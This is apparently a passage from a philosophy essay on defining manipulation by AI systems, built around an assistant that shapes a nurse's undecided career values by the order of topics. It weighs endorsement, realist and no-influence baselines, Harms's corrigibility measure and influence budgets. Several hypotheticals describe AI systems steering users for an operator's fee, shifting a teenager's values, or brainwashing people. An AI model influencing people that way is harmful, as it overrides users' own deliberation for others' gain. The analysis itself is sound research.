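Hanna, Gorin and Renzo also all require the influence to be intentional or deliberate, which makes their accounts harder to apply to AI systems. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that we often cannot identify one when an algorithm selects the posts and advertisements people see. The same could be true of the nurse's assistant if the operator simply trained it on how many users joined the agency and nobody thought about the order of topics. This problem is separate from the nurse's missing values, since one could drop the requirement of intention and keep the baseline. But it means that even an account with a good baseline might not apply to her assistant.

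### Ideals, interests and mistakes

Under Barnhill's definition, an influence counts as manipulation only if it makes someone fall short of an ideal for belief, desire or emotion, and does so in a way that is typically or probably against her self-interest.

We need to know what the ideals are to apply the first test. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, suggests ideals such as attending to what is true and relevant, and wanting most what one believes one has most reason to do, though he admits that we have no procedure for deciding what is relevant. The nurse's beliefs are true, and her excitement about running a ward fits the facts. Her friends and her patients are both relevant, but whether the patients should have had most of her attention depends on how much they matter. At the start she had no belief about what she had most reason to do, so her desires couldn't conflict with one.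 By the end she has such a belief, and her desires match it.

The second test would be hard to apply to this nurse. If her self-interest consists in getting what she cares about most, it is as indeterminate as her values. Barnhill's word "typically" lets us look beyond her case, and steering people towards a job for a fee is probably bad for most of them, even if it wasn't bad for her. But the second test matters only if the assistant has also made her fall short of some ideal.

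With the Mistake Account, Noggle tries to explain both tricks and pressure as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. Tricks work by giving people faulty mental states, such as false beliefs. Pressure, according to Noggle, works only if the target makes the mistake of acting *akratically*, meaning against her own better judgment.

For example, a recruiter from the staffing agency rings the nurse every evening. The nurse has already concluded that she should stay where she is, but eventually she signs up just to stop the calls. She has made a mistake by her own standards, so Noggle can call this manipulation. Now suppose that the recruiter makes the same calls before the nurse has reached any conclusion, and she signs up for the same reason. She has no judgment in favour of staying to act against, so it seems that she hasn't acted akratically and that the recruiter hasn't manipulated her.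 This result is odd because undecided people are, if anything, easier to wear down.

Noggle could reply that the nurse had made some other judgment. Most people think they shouldn't choose a job to stop a phone ringing, and someone can be sure of this without knowing whether her career or her home comes first. That is a good reply, and it probably covers most cases of pressure. It doesn't obviously cover the assistant, which puts no pressure on the nurse, and she may never have considered whether the order of topics should influence her.

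The claim about akrasia is also open to doubt for reasons unrelated to indeterminate values. The encyclopedia entry says it remains to be seen whether the claim will convince people, and cites criticism by Shlomo Cohen. Giving in can be quite sensible if a pest is persistent enough and the stakes are low. The target might then make no mistake, though most of us would still say the pest had manipulated her. The entry adds that Noggle thinks one can restate his account in terms of tracking reasons. If so, his account raises the same questions as Gorin's.

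### If reasons do not depend on her attitudes

Several of these accounts ran into trouble because they depend on how much the patients and the friends really matter, and we assumed that only the nurse's attitudes could settle that. A *realist* about reasons rejects this assumption, holding that how much weight she should give to her friendships is a fact that doesn't depend on what she happens to care about. Similarly, if friendship, achievement and health are good for people whether or not they want them, there may be a fact about which job would be better for her. In either case, the assistant may have moved her away from what she has reason to do or what is in her interests, even if her values are indeterminate.

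Many people already think a little like this. If someone gave up every friend she had for a slightly better job, most of us would think she had made a mistake, even if she approved of it afterwards.

Still, realism alone doesn't guarantee an answer, because the independent reasons might themselves leave two careers on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense. When a person's values are indeterminate because her options are roughly equal, those reasons will often be roughly balanced too, as they may well be in the nurse's case.

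Realism helps more with questions that a person has never thought about. A teenager, for example, may never have considered how much the suffering of strangers should matter to him. Suppose a chatbot leads him, over several months, to conclude that it doesn't matter at all. He had no view for the chatbot to distort, so an account based on his values offers little basis for judging the chatbot's influence. A realist can say that the chatbot moved him away from what he has reason to care about, and I suspect most people would want to say the same.

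The first problem with a realist definition is that someone has to decide what the reasons are. People disagree about whether a vocation is worth leaving friends for, and a regulator who used the definition would have to take a side. This can produce false accusations as well as missed cases. The encyclopedia entry describes Sarah Skwire's complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire argued that they called various sales practices manipulative because they couldn't otherwise explain consumers' choices, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. Similarly, an official who admired ambition might suspect manipulation whenever a nurse turned down a promotion.

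The second problem is that a realist definition may permit an adviser to steer people for their own good. Tarsney raises this objection to objective standards for AI. Suppose a system aims to make people believe what the evidence supports and do what is in fact good. It might conceal evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people justifiably believe vaccines are generally safe. It might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to people who care too little about their future health. We would ordinarily call this deception or manipulation, but an objective standard would allow it and might require it. Tarsney adds that we would need controversial judgments about the good to tell benign steering from malign, so in practice AI systems would promote the values of their developers or regulators. He takes no position on paternalism in general, and proposes instead to judge AI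 influence by what people would endorse under favourable conditions.

A realist can answer part of this by insisting on truth at every step, not only in the final conclusion, because exaggerating the benefits of exercise gives people false beliefs. Renzo's account allows a similar answer, since someone who exercises because of benefits that don't exist is doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and so the system has made her fall short. Renzo also argues that a paternalistic manipulator treats the target's happiness as an end but doesn't treat the target as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends.

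But these answers work because the system in Tarsney's examples misleads people. They don't apply to truthful steering, as in the nurse's case. Suppose there is a fact about which of her two values deserves more weight. If it is her career, the career-first conversation moved her towards her reasons, using only true and relevant considerations. If it is her home, the same conversation, with the same fee behind it, moved her away from them. On a realist account that looks only at where she ended up, the operator manipulated her in the second case but not in the first. Yet her complaint about the fee seems equally good in both, and she could make it without working out which life is better.

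The realist might say that choosing the order for money can be wrong even if it isn't manipulative. That is fair, but then the complaint about the fee no longer depends on the realist baseline.

Not all truthful steering is sinister, either. Parents and teachers try to get children to care about things they think are worthwhile, and most people are glad that they do. Tarsney argues that AI is different partly because of who ends up choosing the values. A teacher with a mistaken idea of the good life affects a few hundred pupils, who also have other teachers, while an assistant with millions of users could repeat the same mistake in every conversation.

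A more modest realist could rely only on goods that hardly anyone disputes, such as health and safety. On this view, an assistant that led the nurse into a job that was going to ruin her health would have moved her away from her interests. But she almost certainly cares about her health already, so judging by her own values would usually lead to the same verdict. Tarsney makes the related point that paternalism is generally unnecessary where the judgments behind it are uncontroversial.

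One common argument against steering also becomes weaker when values are indeterminate. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. The welfarist ground is that a manipulator replaces the choice of someone who probably knows more about her own life with that of an outsider who probably knows less. This is convincing about many things, such as how well the nurse sleeps after a night shift and which of her friends would visit. But if nothing yet settles how much her career matters relative to her home, she has no special knowledge of that for the assistant to override. If instead the relative importance of career and home is a fact independent of her attitudes, it isn't obvious that she knows it better than a thoughtful outsider would. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. That objection is the better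 one for her to use because it doesn't depend on who knows more.

### If reasons come from her own judgments

Sharon Street's constructivism avoids the realist's disputes about the good. On her view, a person has a reason to do something when her judgment that she has it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons, together with the facts. An adviser therefore can't justify steering her by appealing to a good that she has no reason, from that standpoint, to care about.

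But Street's view brings the indeterminacy back. The nurse judges that the patients are a reason to move and that her friends are a reason to stay, and both judgments fit well with everything else she thinks. The judgment that the patients outweigh the friends doesn't follow from her other judgments, and neither does its opposite. So on this view there is no fact about which reason is stronger, and an account of manipulation that relies on reasons has no baseline for the very choice that depended on the order of topics.

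Street's view seemed to give the diner, whose judgments about soup and salad were contradictory, no reason to choose either. The nurse has a reason on each side and lacks only a way to compare them. If the assistant had kept her from thinking about her friends at all, it would have interfered with her response to a reason she definitely had.

Other constructivists, who follow Kant, think that being an agent gives a person some reasons, whatever she cares about. If they are right, everyone shares a small baseline. It might include a reason not to treat other people merely as tools, which would help with the teenager's case. It is much harder to see how this baseline could settle whether a nurse should move to another city.

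On Street's view, we also have to decide whether to test an influence against the reasons a person has before it or after it. By the end of the career-first conversation, the nurse judges that her career comes first. That judgment fits with the rest of what she thinks, so she has most reason to move, and moving is an excellent response to her reasons. The home-first conversation would have given her most reason to stay, and staying would have been just as good a response. If we use the reasons she has afterwards, an influencer can always pass the test by changing her judgments thoroughly enough, and a cult that converted her completely would do better than an assistant that left her with doubts. If we use the reasons she had beforehand, the cult fails because it overturned judgments she had already made, but those reasons don't favour either of the assistant's two conversations over the other.

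## Can endorsement on reflection serve as the baseline?

Tarsney proposes judging an influence by what its target would endorse after reflection. The nurse, rather than a regulator, would then decide whether a vocation is worth leaving friends for, and she would do so under better conditions than she usually has.

### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney calls a person's conditions *semi-ideal* with respect to a choice when two things are true:

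1. Someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to the choice.
2. She has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity in general, for example on the public internet. A statement, which can be anything from a sentence to a long conversation, is manipulative if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. The test compares two options: the one the statement tends to make her choose, and the one she would have chosen if the speaker had said nothing. The statement is manipulative if these differ and, in semi-ideal conditions, she would regard the first as worse than the second for someone in her actual position.

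The last few words matter because a well-informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't need to because she would already know them. So Tarsney asks what the informed person would endorse for the uninformed one, not what she would do herself.

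The definition works well for lies. Suppose the nurse would have stayed where she was, but the assistant falsely tells her that the new ward is fully staffed, and she moves. If she saw the real staffing figures and had a fortnight to think, she would say that someone in her position should have stayed, so the lie was manipulative. We don't have to work out what the assistant intended, or whether it can intend anything. The influence doesn't have to be covert either, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for.

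In Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, a nurse sees only publicly available information, may draw the wrong conclusions from it or reason badly, and has limited time. Tarsney doesn't require her to know everything and reason perfectly because nobody can find out what a person would want under those fully ideal conditions, so applying that standard would reintroduce paternalism. But an evaluator can put people in something close to semi-ideal conditions and see what they say.

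The evaluator would need to measure three things: what people choose without the AI system's output, what they choose after seeing it, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. Tarsney would compare these across many people and choices. He estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so he suggests training "defensive" AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. That would help with the lie about staffing but do little for the nurse in the original example, who already has the context. A defensive system would also have to present its notes in some order.

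### The nurse in semi-ideal conditions

By the end of either conversation, the nurse has heard every relevant consideration and had several weeks to think, so she is already close to semi-ideal conditions. She endorses moving after the career-first conversation and staying after the home-first one. If we judge each conversation by the reflection it produced, neither is manipulative.

Suppose instead that an evaluator asks what she would have endorsed after a separate period of reflection. The evaluator has to choose an order too. If she would have stayed without any advice, the results are:

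| Conversation | Evaluator starts with career | Evaluator starts with home |
|---|---|---|
| Career-first: she moves | Not manipulative, because she endorses moving | Manipulative, because she endorses staying |
| Home-first: she stays | Not manipulative, because her choice hasn't changed | Not manipulative, because her choice hasn't changed |

The bottom row is odd because the home-first conversation changed her values as much as the other did. Tarsney's definition covers choices, so a change in values counts only if it changes what she does. We could extend it to values by asking which ones she would endorse, but then the verdict on the home-first conversation would also depend on the evaluator's order.

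A defender of the definition might say that the evaluator left out a relevant fact, that the nurse would have reached the opposite view if the topics had come in the other order. Strictly, this isn't publicly available information, but it seems reasonable to tell her. She might then decide that neither option is worse than the other. In that case, the definition permits the career-first conversation despite the fee, because it didn't lead her to anything she regards as worse. Or she might keep whichever view she has, just as someone can still love her sport after learning that she would have loved a different one if she had grown up elsewhere. The verdicts would then conflict again.

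An evaluator can also miss the order problem in the data. They can't wipe the nurse's memory and try the other order, so they would have to compare different people. Suppose 200 nurses in similar positions are randomly assigned to hear about career first or home first. In the career-first group, 70 out of 100 endorse moving, and in the home-first group, 30 out of 100 do. That suggests that at least about 40% of the nurses would have answered differently in the other order, though it doesn't identify which ones. An evaluator who used only the career-first order would see a 70–30 split and could easily mistake it for ordinary disagreement among people with settled values.

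### Averages, agreement and conventions

One repair is to average over all the possible orders. If the nurse endorses moving in half of them, her baseline is an even split. But if she was already evenly torn before anyone spoke to her, any conversation that helped her decide would move her away from that baseline, and a friend who patiently asked good questions would count as manipulating her.

The average also depends on how we divide the topics. With one item for career and one for home, half of the possible orders start with career. If we split career into the ward, the training and the patients, three-quarters of them do. If the first topic has the most influence, this split alone could change her baseline, even though nothing about her has changed.

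Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss a more elaborate kind of averaging, inspired by Nick Bostrom. It would simulate versions of a person who had developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade in a parliament. They note that the members must be chosen carefully, since if most paths would drive her insane, a random selection could fill the parliament with insane versions of her. They offer the method as a way for an AI system to estimate what someone values, and accept that it may be inadequate as a definition of what is valuable for her. That is reasonable if there is something to estimate. For the nurse, the result would depend partly on which versions were included and how their votes were counted.

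A more promising repair is to call an influence manipulative only if the nurse would reject its result whatever order she considered things in. If the assistant had brought her to value money above both her patients and her friends, she would probably reject that in any order. But her verdict on career and home depends on the order, so neither conversation would count as manipulative under this rule. If rejection in a single order were enough, almost any advice that helped an undecided person decide would count as manipulative.

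Finally, a regulator could choose one procedure by convention, such as giving people all the considerations on a single page and two weeks to think. Law often needs conventions like this, and a voting age of 18 is useful even though nothing special happens on an eighteenth birthday. But here the convention would create the nurse's baseline, and a different layout might have reversed the verdict on the same conversation. A company could also copy the official layout whenever it favoured its product. Randomising the layout would prevent that, but the verdict in her case would then depend on chance.

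### Ideal advisers and their critics

Tarsney's definition draws on *ideal-adviser theories*, which hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would advise. Critics of these theories had already noticed the problem of order. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

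Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is amnesia. The nurse's adviser would spend five years running the ward, forget them, spend five years at home among her friends, and then recover both sets of memories. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the adviser might still misjudge one or both lives. Sobel also points out that a person's perspective changes over time, so one person may have many informed selves who give conflicting advice.

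Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* summarises two further objections from Connie Rosati. First, an adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness would need a character so changeable that she would have no independent personality from which to prefer either. Second, even if such an adviser could exist, the real person might not care what she wanted. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of her would like it.

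Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments don't apply to accounts that require less than full information. Tarsney's account requires much less. His nurse doesn't have to live two lives or become a different sort of person, so much of this criticism doesn't apply to his account.

But one older objection applies even when there is very little information. David Velleman argued, against Richard Brandt's version of the theory, that the same facts can move people differently depending on the form they take. The nurse could read a table of patient outcomes or watch a short film about one patient, and neither is the neutral way to present the facts. The order of her topics raises the same difficulty, even when the list is short.

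It is also unclear why reflection should have authority at all. A reader quotes an objection by David Enoch in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online reconstruction of Sobel's argument. We check that a watch has a good battery because we want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in checking the battery. Similarly, if reflection creates the nurse's values instead of discovering them, why should careful reflection count for more than a snap judgment?

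The best answer is that reflection corrects factual mistakes, which a person can make even if she creates her own values. Someone who wants water shouldn't drink from a glass that turns out to contain bleach. This explains why the nurse should learn how many nurses work on the ward, but it doesn't explain why she should hear about them before or after hearing about her friends.

A reader commenting on Gwern's essay accepts the indeterminacy. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life ranks above the other for her. A theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. I think this is right about well-being, but it is harder to accept in a theory of manipulation, because people whose values are unsettled are the ones a company can most easily push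 toward whatever makes it money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for advanced AI, *coherent extrapolated volition*, applies the idea to humanity as a whole. The system would act on roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The definition, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote it, covers wishes on which the extrapolation converges, so it doesn't settle a case like the nurse's, where reflection diverges.

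### Choosing which reflection to trust

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what would make one idealised version of a person the right one. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her ideal self have read it? After reading it, she would think it had shown her something important, but now it looks to her like brainwashing. Full information seems to require reading the novel, but knowing all the facts wouldn't tell her what to want for its own sake.

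She could choose a way of reflecting that she already trusts, but people have conflicting views about how to reflect, and those views may depend on what they recently read or ate. Those views can also be mistaken, since someone might willingly choose a procedure that locked in her present ignorance. If she instead asks what her ideal self would choose, she needs to know which ideal self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting procedure by a vote held under the best voting procedure. It also isn't enough that a procedure leads her to approve of that procedure, because brainwashing could do the same.

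Different ways of reflecting may agree more than one would expect, and Carlsmith thinks they will probably agree on a lot in any case. For example, hardly any of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. He concludes that where they disagree, it is up to the actual person to decide which to listen to, and that she partly creates who she is by deciding. This resembles Ruth Chang's idea that a person can commit herself when her given reasons don't settle the choice.

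If Carlsmith is right, the nurse can make a complaint that doesn't require a baseline. It was up to her to decide which way of reflecting to trust, and the operator made part of that decision for her by choosing the order. She could make this complaint whether she ended up on the ward or at home. But a friend who picked an order without thinking also made part of the decision, so the complaint needs something more, perhaps about the operator's reasons or about whether she had a chance to choose the order herself.

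### Better off, as judged by themselves

Policymakers have a simpler test. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say their recommendations aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them get what they want, as a map helps a visitor find the maternity ward. In the second, people have a self-control problem, and a nudge helps them overcome it, as when a smoker who wants to quit gets a reminder.

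In the remaining cases, people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or the nudge shapes their later preferences. Sunstein accepts that the test then doesn't give a unique answer without further work. The nurse's case is one of these, since she would judge herself better off after either conversation.

In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sunstein's view that in these cases "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into what is good for people. That may be sensible policy, but it no longer uses the nurse's own judgment as the baseline, and it faces the same difficulties as any account based on her interests.

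The economist Robert Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. On the broader reading, the test covers many nudges but doesn't rule out paternalism. On the narrower one, it is more plausible that people want to make the choices a nudge leads them to, but the test covers far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein intend. Sugden's paper is about nudges towards healthy lifestyles, and many people have some settled wish to be healthy. The nurse has no settled wish to put either her career or her home first, so the narrower reading doesn't help her.

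Economists often try to rescue the test by looking for the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it implicitly treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The shell causes mistakes, and the economist tries to work out what the agent wants. Thoma (2020) describes the same approach as ascribing consistent "latent" preferences to people whose behaviour isn't consistent.

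Purification would treat the order's effect on the nurse as part of the shell. But if we take away everything that depends on the order, she has no ranking of her career against her home. We have no reason to think that a more rational self inside her has already decided between them.

The charge is controversial. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions three criticisms he finds in the paper: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. An economist can also reply that purification doesn't require an agent inside anyone's head, because purified preferences are a model of what the person would want without certain errors. I think this reply is fair when we can name the error, such as a wrong belief about the salary. To use it for the nurse,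 the economist would have to say which of the two orders was the error.

### Approval and regret afterwards

People can be glad of their new values even if they were manipulated into them, so asking them afterwards, though much easier, is a poor test. The nurse is glad in both versions, but so is someone whom a cult has brainwashed, and Carroll and colleagues' Bob would be glad of his conspiracy theories. Suppose that nine in ten people approve of their new values after good teaching, and nine in ten after brainwashing. A person's approval is then no evidence of which one she went through. If brainwashing produces approval more often than teaching does, her approval is slight evidence that she was brainwashed.

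Asking her to judge the influence as well as her new values doesn't solve the problem, because she will judge it partly by those values. If Carlsmith's novel converts her to egoism, she will recommend the novel because egoism now seems to her an important truth. Her approval is a reason to trust the influence only if we already trust the judgment it shaped, which is circular.

Waiting a few years may not help either. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that big decisions often change the standards by which a person later judges her life, so that she may have no reason to choose one way or the other. After five years on the ward, the nurse may care more about her work and have fewer friends back home to miss. After five years at home, she may find it hard to see why anyone would move for a job. Either way, she would have good things to say about the life she had, but she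 would not be a neutral judge of the other one.

People's approval of how they grew up is still often reasonable. Someone who is glad that her parents taught her to read can point to things she can now do, which others can check. That evidence makes her approval convincing, and the nurse has no such evidence to support her approval of her vocation.

Regret deserves more attention than approval because the influencer usually wasn't trying to produce it. If the nurse moves and wishes a year later that she hadn't, the assistant's success can't explain her regret. The ward may have got a terrible new manager, which would be bad luck and no sign of manipulation. Or she may have been more attached to her home all along than she realised. In that case, her values were less indeterminate than they seemed, and the career-first conversation led her away from them.

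But regret can also come from a new influence. Suppose the nurse spends that year talking to a different assistant, which always begins by mentioning the friends she left behind. Her regret would then count for no more than her earlier approval did. It would count for more if she could point to something that went wrong in the original conversation, such as a question the first assistant kept avoiding, or if she had regretted the move before anyone encouraged her to.

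Regret is more useful as evidence about large numbers of people. If an operator assigned the order of topics at random, and 40% of the career-first users who moved regretted it, compared with 10% of the home-first users who stayed, a regulator would have good reason to investigate. Perhaps many of those who moved had leaned towards home from the start, or perhaps the jobs were worse than they looked. Equally low regret in both groups would be harder to interpret, because both conversations could have settled questions that really were open, or both could have made people content with whatever they had chosen.

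## Can the person's uninfluenced values serve as the baseline?

Instead of asking the nurse to reflect, an evaluator could compare her with how she would have turned out if the assistant had done nothing. With this *no-influence case* as the baseline, nobody has to decide what a good life is or which order of topics leads to the most trustworthy reflection. The comparison also allows for ordinary change. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for a year would have changed in that year anyway, so only the difference the chatbot made to his values counts.

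### Threats and offers

Philosophers have long argued about a similar comparison in the theory of coercion. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most work since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay explains coercion by how the coerced person's situation changes from a baseline. A robber who demands a man's wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, because refusing will leave the man worse off than he was before. If a shop proposes to sell him a coat for £50, that is an offer, because he can refuse and be where he was.

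Nozick's baseline is the normal and expected course of events, but what normally happens can be terrible. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires of the owner. Nozick wanted "expected" to cover both readings, which leaves the question of what to do when they conflict. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 account builds morality into the baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also thinks several baselines are useful and the right one depends on what is at issue.

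Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline for another reason. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are now worse off than they normally would be, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is how things would have gone without the contribution of the person making the proposal. The no-influence case applies the same idea to values, using those the person would have held without the influence.

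Subtracting the influencer works less well, though, when the influencer withholds information. Suppose the assistant has information that the nurse's own hospital is about to create a senior post, but doesn't mention it because the post wouldn't earn the assistant's operator a fee. She wouldn't have heard about the post without the assistant either, so by this baseline its silence made no difference to her. A moral baseline handles this case better because it compares her with how she would have developed if the operator had told her what it ought to have.

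A moral baseline is less helpful in the original example. Perhaps the operator ought to have ignored the fee, but an assistant that ignored it could still have started with either her career or her home, and the two starting points would have led her to opposite values. So we might know that the operator acted wrongly without knowing which values she would have had if it had acted well.

The comparison with coercion also fails for a more basic reason. The robber's victim would rather keep both his wallet and his life, and we rely on that ranking when we say refusing makes him worse off. But the assistant changed the nurse's ranking itself. Even if we knew exactly how she would have turned out on her own, we would need some other way to decide whether the change was for the worse.

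### Influence as a departure from inaction

Carroll and colleagues give the no-influence case a formal definition. They imagine an inaction policy, under which the AI system does nothing at every step. A person's *natural reward evolution* is how her reward function would then change over time, with a probability for each path it might take. The system influences her if its policy changes any of those probabilities:

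P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is inaction, and θ at each step is the person's state of mind, which determines how she scores what happens.

A system can influence people without intending to. Carroll and colleagues mention a system whose only goal is to behave as randomly as possible. If its behaviour happens to change people, it has influenced them. Not requiring intention is an advantage in the nurse's case, where there may be no intention to find.

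The full set of scores for Bob and the conspiracy theories is:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System exposes him to conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

If the system adds up whatever score Bob gives at the time, the totals are:

| Steps | Total if the system always leaves him alone | Total if it always exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
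| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob therefore yields a net gain from the third step onward. The case is normatively ambiguous because original Bob would score ten steps of constant exposure at −1,000, while converted Bob would score them at +1,000.

The no-influence case seems to resolve this ambiguity. If the system had left Bob alone, he would have kept his original values, so those values are the baseline and the system moved him away from them. Most people would agree.

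But Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. After exercising, she feels energetic and scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. The trainer's nudge moves her exactly as far from her natural course as the conspiracy theories moved Bob from his, yet many people would welcome it.

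Carroll and colleagues argue that if nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, no general rule that uses only the mathematical structure can give the correct answer in both cases. They don't insist that the trainer should nudge Diana; perhaps that would be paternalistic, and she is entitled to her evening on the couch. One could reply that the model leaves out important differences, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description. But if the two cases differ because of truth and health, the no-influence case doesn't explain the difference.

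We could instead use the person's uninfluenced values to judge the outcome, without counting every departure from them as distortion. These two uses of the no-influence case can give different answers. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, and he would then find that he hated being a poet. The assistant would have changed his values a great deal, but his uninfluenced values favour its influence.

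For the nurse, this second use gives an answer only if she would have settled the question on her own. If she would still be undecided, we can't use her uninfluenced values to judge whether moving or staying is the better result.

### Penalties and limits

Max Harms made a cruder proposal in 2024, which Byrnes (2026) discusses in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. His formal measure of *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, compares the values a person would probably have under the system's policy with those she would probably have if the system did nothing. Their similarity is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms multiplies this number by a score for how much power the system gives her. If a system scored 60 for empowering the nurse and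 the similarity were 0.5, the result would be 30.

This measure can penalise changes that aren't bad, and Harms doesn't claim otherwise. It would discourage a system even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone if the conversation led her to revise her values in a way she would approve of. Harms adopted the measure as a stopgap because there was no known formal way to tell good changes from bad ones.

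The measure can also reward a system for undoing a good change. Suppose the assistant recommends a novel that makes the nurse care more about her friends. The assistant could raise its similarity score by talking her out of her new concern. Harms acknowledges that a system might even brainwash people into unlearning changes it had caused.

Kanwal and Tran prefer to limit influence without penalising all of it. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a reference policy. The system must keep the sum of these distances within a budget, B, and each distance below a maximum, δ.

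Suppose we score the weight the nurse gives her career from 0 to 1, and she would have stayed at 0.5 on her own. The career-first conversation raises her score by 0.05 a week for six weeks, until it reaches 0.8. Her weekly distances from 0.5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05. If the home-first conversation lowers her score to 0.2 at the same rate, the distances are identical, so any budget that allows one conversation also allows the other.

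Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast a person changes, but their formula limits how far the person is from the reference at any one time. With δ at 0.1, the conversation breaks the limit in the third week, although the nurse has never moved more than 0.05 in a week. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the nurse stays at 0.8, each further week adds another 0.3. This is defensible because a lasting change matters more than a passing one, but it also means a teacher who gives someone a lifelong love of music may use up far more of the budget than an advertisement that person forgets by the weekend.

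They allow reference policies other than inaction, such as minimal intervention in some settings or a human tutor in education. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing course already involves harm, as with addiction, violence or discrimination. This flexibility is sensible, but someone then has to choose the reference. A careers adviser might lead the nurse towards promotion, and an old friend might lead her towards home. To choose between them, we would have to decide which influence is acceptable, which is what a baseline for manipulation was supposed to help us decide.

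### True information

Byrnes doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely, and objects to Harms's measure because even true information changes what people want. Harms replied in the comments on the essay that the measure should cover only what someone ultimately cares about, not their plans. In Harms's example, an AI system may tell Harms that the store is closed, which would change a plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much Harms cares about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that the objection might be overstated.

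Harms's reply works for much of what the assistant tells the nurse. If she learns that the promotion pays less than she thought, she may decide against it without caring any more or less about money. Carroll and colleagues also think it would be strange to treat a change of belief alone as a change in someone's reward function. But they doubt that anyone can fully separate beliefs from preferences in practice, because the usual methods for learning what people want pick up both.

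The reply also has a drawback. A person who learns how pigs live and comes to care about them may have been badly informed before, and many people would say she had been educated. Harms's measure treats this the same as propaganda with an equally large effect. Harms accepts this, and explicitly raises the worry that an AI system could warp people's values by telling them a series of facts. That worry is reasonable, since a system with millions of true stories to choose from could probably make people care about all sorts of things. But the size of the change doesn't show whether the system has warped someone's values or improved them.

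The distinction between plans and values is hardest to apply when values are indeterminate. Suppose the nurse had already decided that her career mattered twice as much as her home. Hearing how many patients the new ward treats would then change her estimate of what the job offers, and perhaps her plan, but not the weight she gives her career. The actual nurse has not settled on a weight, so when she thinks about the patients, she is both learning about the job and working out how much such work matters to her. A true sentence can both inform her and shape her values, so Harms's measure would have to penalise the assistant for informing her.

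### What the no-influence case contains

Without the assistant, other influences would still have shaped the nurse's values. Her sister wants her to stay, her colleagues want promotions, and a bus with the agency's advertisement on its side passes her house every morning. She might also have met an old friend at the station and decided that she could never leave. Nothing makes the values she would have formed this way more truly hers than the ones she formed with the assistant.

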